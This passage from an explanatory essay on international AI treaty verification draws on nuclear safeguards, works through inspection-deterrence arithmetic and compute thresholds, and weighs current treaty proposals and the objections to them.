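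People can also reveal secret activity that technical methods miss. In 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly exposed the uranium enrichment site at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to international inspectors. An engineer who knew about a secret training run could expose it too, though the risk would be much greater in a country that treats such disclosures as treason.

### How much inspection is enough?

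Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. Let p be the probability of catching a cheat, g the gain if nobody notices, and L the loss if someone does. A government that cheats can expect

(1 − p)g − pL.

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ g/(g + L).

If g is 2 and L is 8, the probability of detection has to reach 2/10, or 20%. Suppose a country has 50 data centres large enough to hide a forbidden training run, and inspectors always recognise one when they visit. They would need to visit ten sites at random during the run. If they missed half of the violations at the sites they visited, they would need to visit 20.

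| Gain if missed (g) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 100 | 8 | 93% |

The bottom row is closer to how a government might see superintelligence if it expected the winner to dominate everyone else. Random inspections would not deter that government unless they were almost certain to detect a violation. They are more promising when the temptation is smaller, such as skipping an expensive test.

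The formula also assumes that somebody punishes the cheat. Downs and colleagues cite Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?" on this point. If other governments acted on only half of the violations that inspectors found, and the cheat kept its gain the rest of the time, detection would have to rise from 20% to 40%. If they acted on fewer than one in five, even perfect inspection would not be enough. Inspectors must also find the violation before the cheat builds an irreversible lead, under the detection-delay condition described earlier.

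### What nuclear safeguards require

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for AI inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the records by counting, weighing and sampling material, and they use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits.

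Inspectors compare the plutonium a plant should have with the amount they find. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships out 15, it should have 105 left. If inspectors find 103, they have to explain the missing two. Large plants are difficult to check because measurements are never perfect. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, ten times the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

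For years, nuclear inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states declare more of their nuclear activities. Inspectors can also ask to visit other locations, often with 24 hours' notice, and can test dust for traces of undeclared work.

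Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let inspectors into their nuclear facilities. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty.

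A similar AI treaty might let the United States and China keep their frontier models while other countries promised not to build any. A country such as Kenya would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access to AI in return, and to doubt a promise that the leading powers would give up their models later. The United States and China could also veto penalties against themselves, so they would need another way to punish each other, such as suspending trade in chips.

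The main difference between software and plutonium is that software is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If a thief copies it, the original stays in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Advanced chips are more like nuclear material, but they also run ordinary services, so finding 10,000 of them is much weaker evidence of a violation than finding undeclared weapons-grade plutonium.

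### Small runs, copies, secrets and outsiders

An agreement that limited large training runs would not catch small ones. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second:

| Chips | Time to reach the limit | Time if better methods need one-eighth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 36 days |
| 100 | About 8 years | About 1 year |

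At first, a developer needs many chips or a long time to exceed the limit, and either makes discovery more likely. If better methods halve the computing power needed each year, after about three years inspectors would have to look for clusters of 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. A developer could also split the work among several sites or improve an existing model. A treaty would therefore have to lower its limit over time and cover further training of existing models, which would affect more and more ordinary research.

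Copied model weights are harder to deal with because no treaty could recall them. Controls on data centres would still make it harder to run thousands of copies at once, but they would do little to stop someone who needed only one copy to help plan a biological attack.

Governments will worry that inspectors might steal model weights or military secrets. Arms control offers a partial answer, since the New START treaty let American and Russian inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The secure testing environments described earlier might similarly protect secrets during AI inspections. A state might still hide a whole site, and inspections of declared data centres would miss it, as inspections of declared nuclear sites in Iraq missed undeclared ones.

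Countries that refuse to sign an AI treaty could host developers who want to avoid its rules. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer dealt with non-members by restricting trade between them and members in the chemicals it controlled. Members of an AI treaty could similarly sell advanced chips only to one another. This would put pressure on most countries, because so few companies make the chips. It would work less well against China, which is building its own supply, and not at all if the United States stayed out and kept its supply of chips.

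### Proposed treaties

Current proposals differ greatly in depth. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. With less than a month until that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

At the Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua reports that he also wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments. The World Internet Conference study of November 2026 also recommends coordinated verification, so that people can compare what developers promise with what they do. The Conference's earlier study, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), proposed a system centred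 on the UN, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments stop it, have drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Members would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training because it would make the limit easier to evade.

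That treaty would be very deep. Its limit is far below the computing power used for leading models even in 2023, so members would give up enormous commercial and military opportunities. If Downs and colleagues are right, it would need correspondingly severe penalties. The treaty would be more plausible in a stag hunt, where governments have less to gain from cheating.

### The case against a treaty

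Some objections would remain even if inspectors could detect every violation. A body that controlled most of the world's advanced chips would have great power, and governments could use its records to watch rivals or suppress competitors. A strict limit could also delay useful medicines and research. People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely will see serious drawbacks and little benefit.

Others object that a treaty would freeze rules for a technology that changes every few months. Negotiators can avoid some of this by putting technical details in an annex, which members can change by vote without renegotiating the whole agreement. Chayes and Chayes point out that many treaties do this. An AI treaty could adjust its training limit this way, although the United States and China might refuse to be bound by a vote they had lost.

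Exact wording helps, but it can't cover every case. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests had five articles, while the later START treaty on nuclear missiles was the size of a telephone book. Chayes and Chayes warn that detail creates its own loopholes. They also describe how the Reagan administration used classified rules, which Soviet lawyers never saw, to decide whether its missile defence tests complied with a treaty. If each government could decide in secret which AI models counted as dangerous, each could claim to comply while its rivals suspected it of cheating.

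An unenforced treaty might also restrain only honest states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, joined it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Many states would probably sign Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for such weapons, since most have already promised not to make them. The verification part of his proposal would be harder to negotiate, because it would require the United States and China to let outsiders examine their best models.
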